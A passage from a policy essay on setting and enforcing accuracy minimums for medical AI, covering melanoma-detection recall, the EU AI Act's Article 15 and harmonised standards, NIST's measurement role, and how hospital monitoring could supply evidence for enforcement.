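Melanoma detection is harder to regulate this way. Doctors biopsy suspicious moles but not the thousands that look harmless, so the number of missed cancers is uncertain. A national minimum of 90% recall would also exclude System B, the only one of the two that a clinic with room for 2,000 people could use. A regulator could reduce these problems by setting separate minimums for systems that replace a dermatologist, support a GP or sort a queue. Hospitals could still demand more, and patients' representatives could argue publicly for a higher minimum before the minimum took effect. The minimums would then exclude the worst systems and leave the choice among the rest to be made locally.

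The EU's 2026 amendment might make such rules easier to introduce, because it allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Those laws cover narrower groups of products, so a numerical limit would be easier to justify in them than in a standard for all high-risk AI. A narrow rule can still go out of date, and companies may do no more than it requires. The limits that AI companies have discussed for frontier models have the same problems, and there is less agreement on what to measure.

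### Measurement without a verdict

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps organisations measure AI systems but doesn't decide whether they are acceptable. US law requires it to advance research on how to measure and assess AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* describes a 2021 meeting where panellists urged evaluators to measure what matters, not just what is easy to measure. IBM's Michael Hind stressed that it is important to know who will use an evaluation. The panellists disagreed on whether benchmarks should put robustness ahead of performance, and some thought this should depend on the system's risks.

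NIST's most visible contribution is its shared tests. For an early face-recognition programme, it gave researchers one set of data to develop their algorithms and kept another back for supervised testing. Companies could not train on the hidden data, and buyers could compare the results. NIST also publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

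This approach lets people agree on how to measure a system even if they disagree about how good it has to be. The framework can also apply to both a bank and a hospital, even though they need different thresholds. But because it is voluntary, a company can ignore it, or follow it carefully and then accept a level of risk that its customers would reject. In medicine the US doesn't rely on NIST alone, since the FDA can keep a device off the market. The EU could similarly combine general standards for measurement with specialised regulators that set minimum levels.

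### What enforcement could settle

No authority has issued an enforcement decision under Article 15 yet, so nobody knows how much freedom providers will have in practice. Suppose the first disputes involve two companies that sell tools for sorting dermatology queues, one with 80% recall and the other with 90%, and both document their reasons. If the authorities accept both, providers will largely be setting their own standards. If an authority rejects the 80% tool because its recall is too low, other companies will probably treat some higher figure as the minimum, even if no law mentions it. They could learn from the decision only if the authority published its reasons.

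Harmonised standards will need a similar check. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply, so an authority would need evidence that the system still isn't accurate enough for its purpose. If authorities almost never bring such cases, the standards committee and the providers will have more power than the wording of the Act suggests.

Hospitals' monitoring could supply the evidence. Fifty hospitals with 20 melanomas each would together have 1,000, enough to estimate a recall of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. An authority could compare that estimate with the level stated in the provider's instructions, and look separately at patients with dark skin. It could also check whether products whose thresholds patients had helped to set had fewer serious errors, or needed fewer corrections after going on sale, than similar products whose makers had decided alone. If so, that would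 be a practical reason to give patients a formal role. To rule out the possibility that better companies simply consult more, the authority could ask a random selection of willing providers to involve patients, then compare their results with those of the other willing providers.
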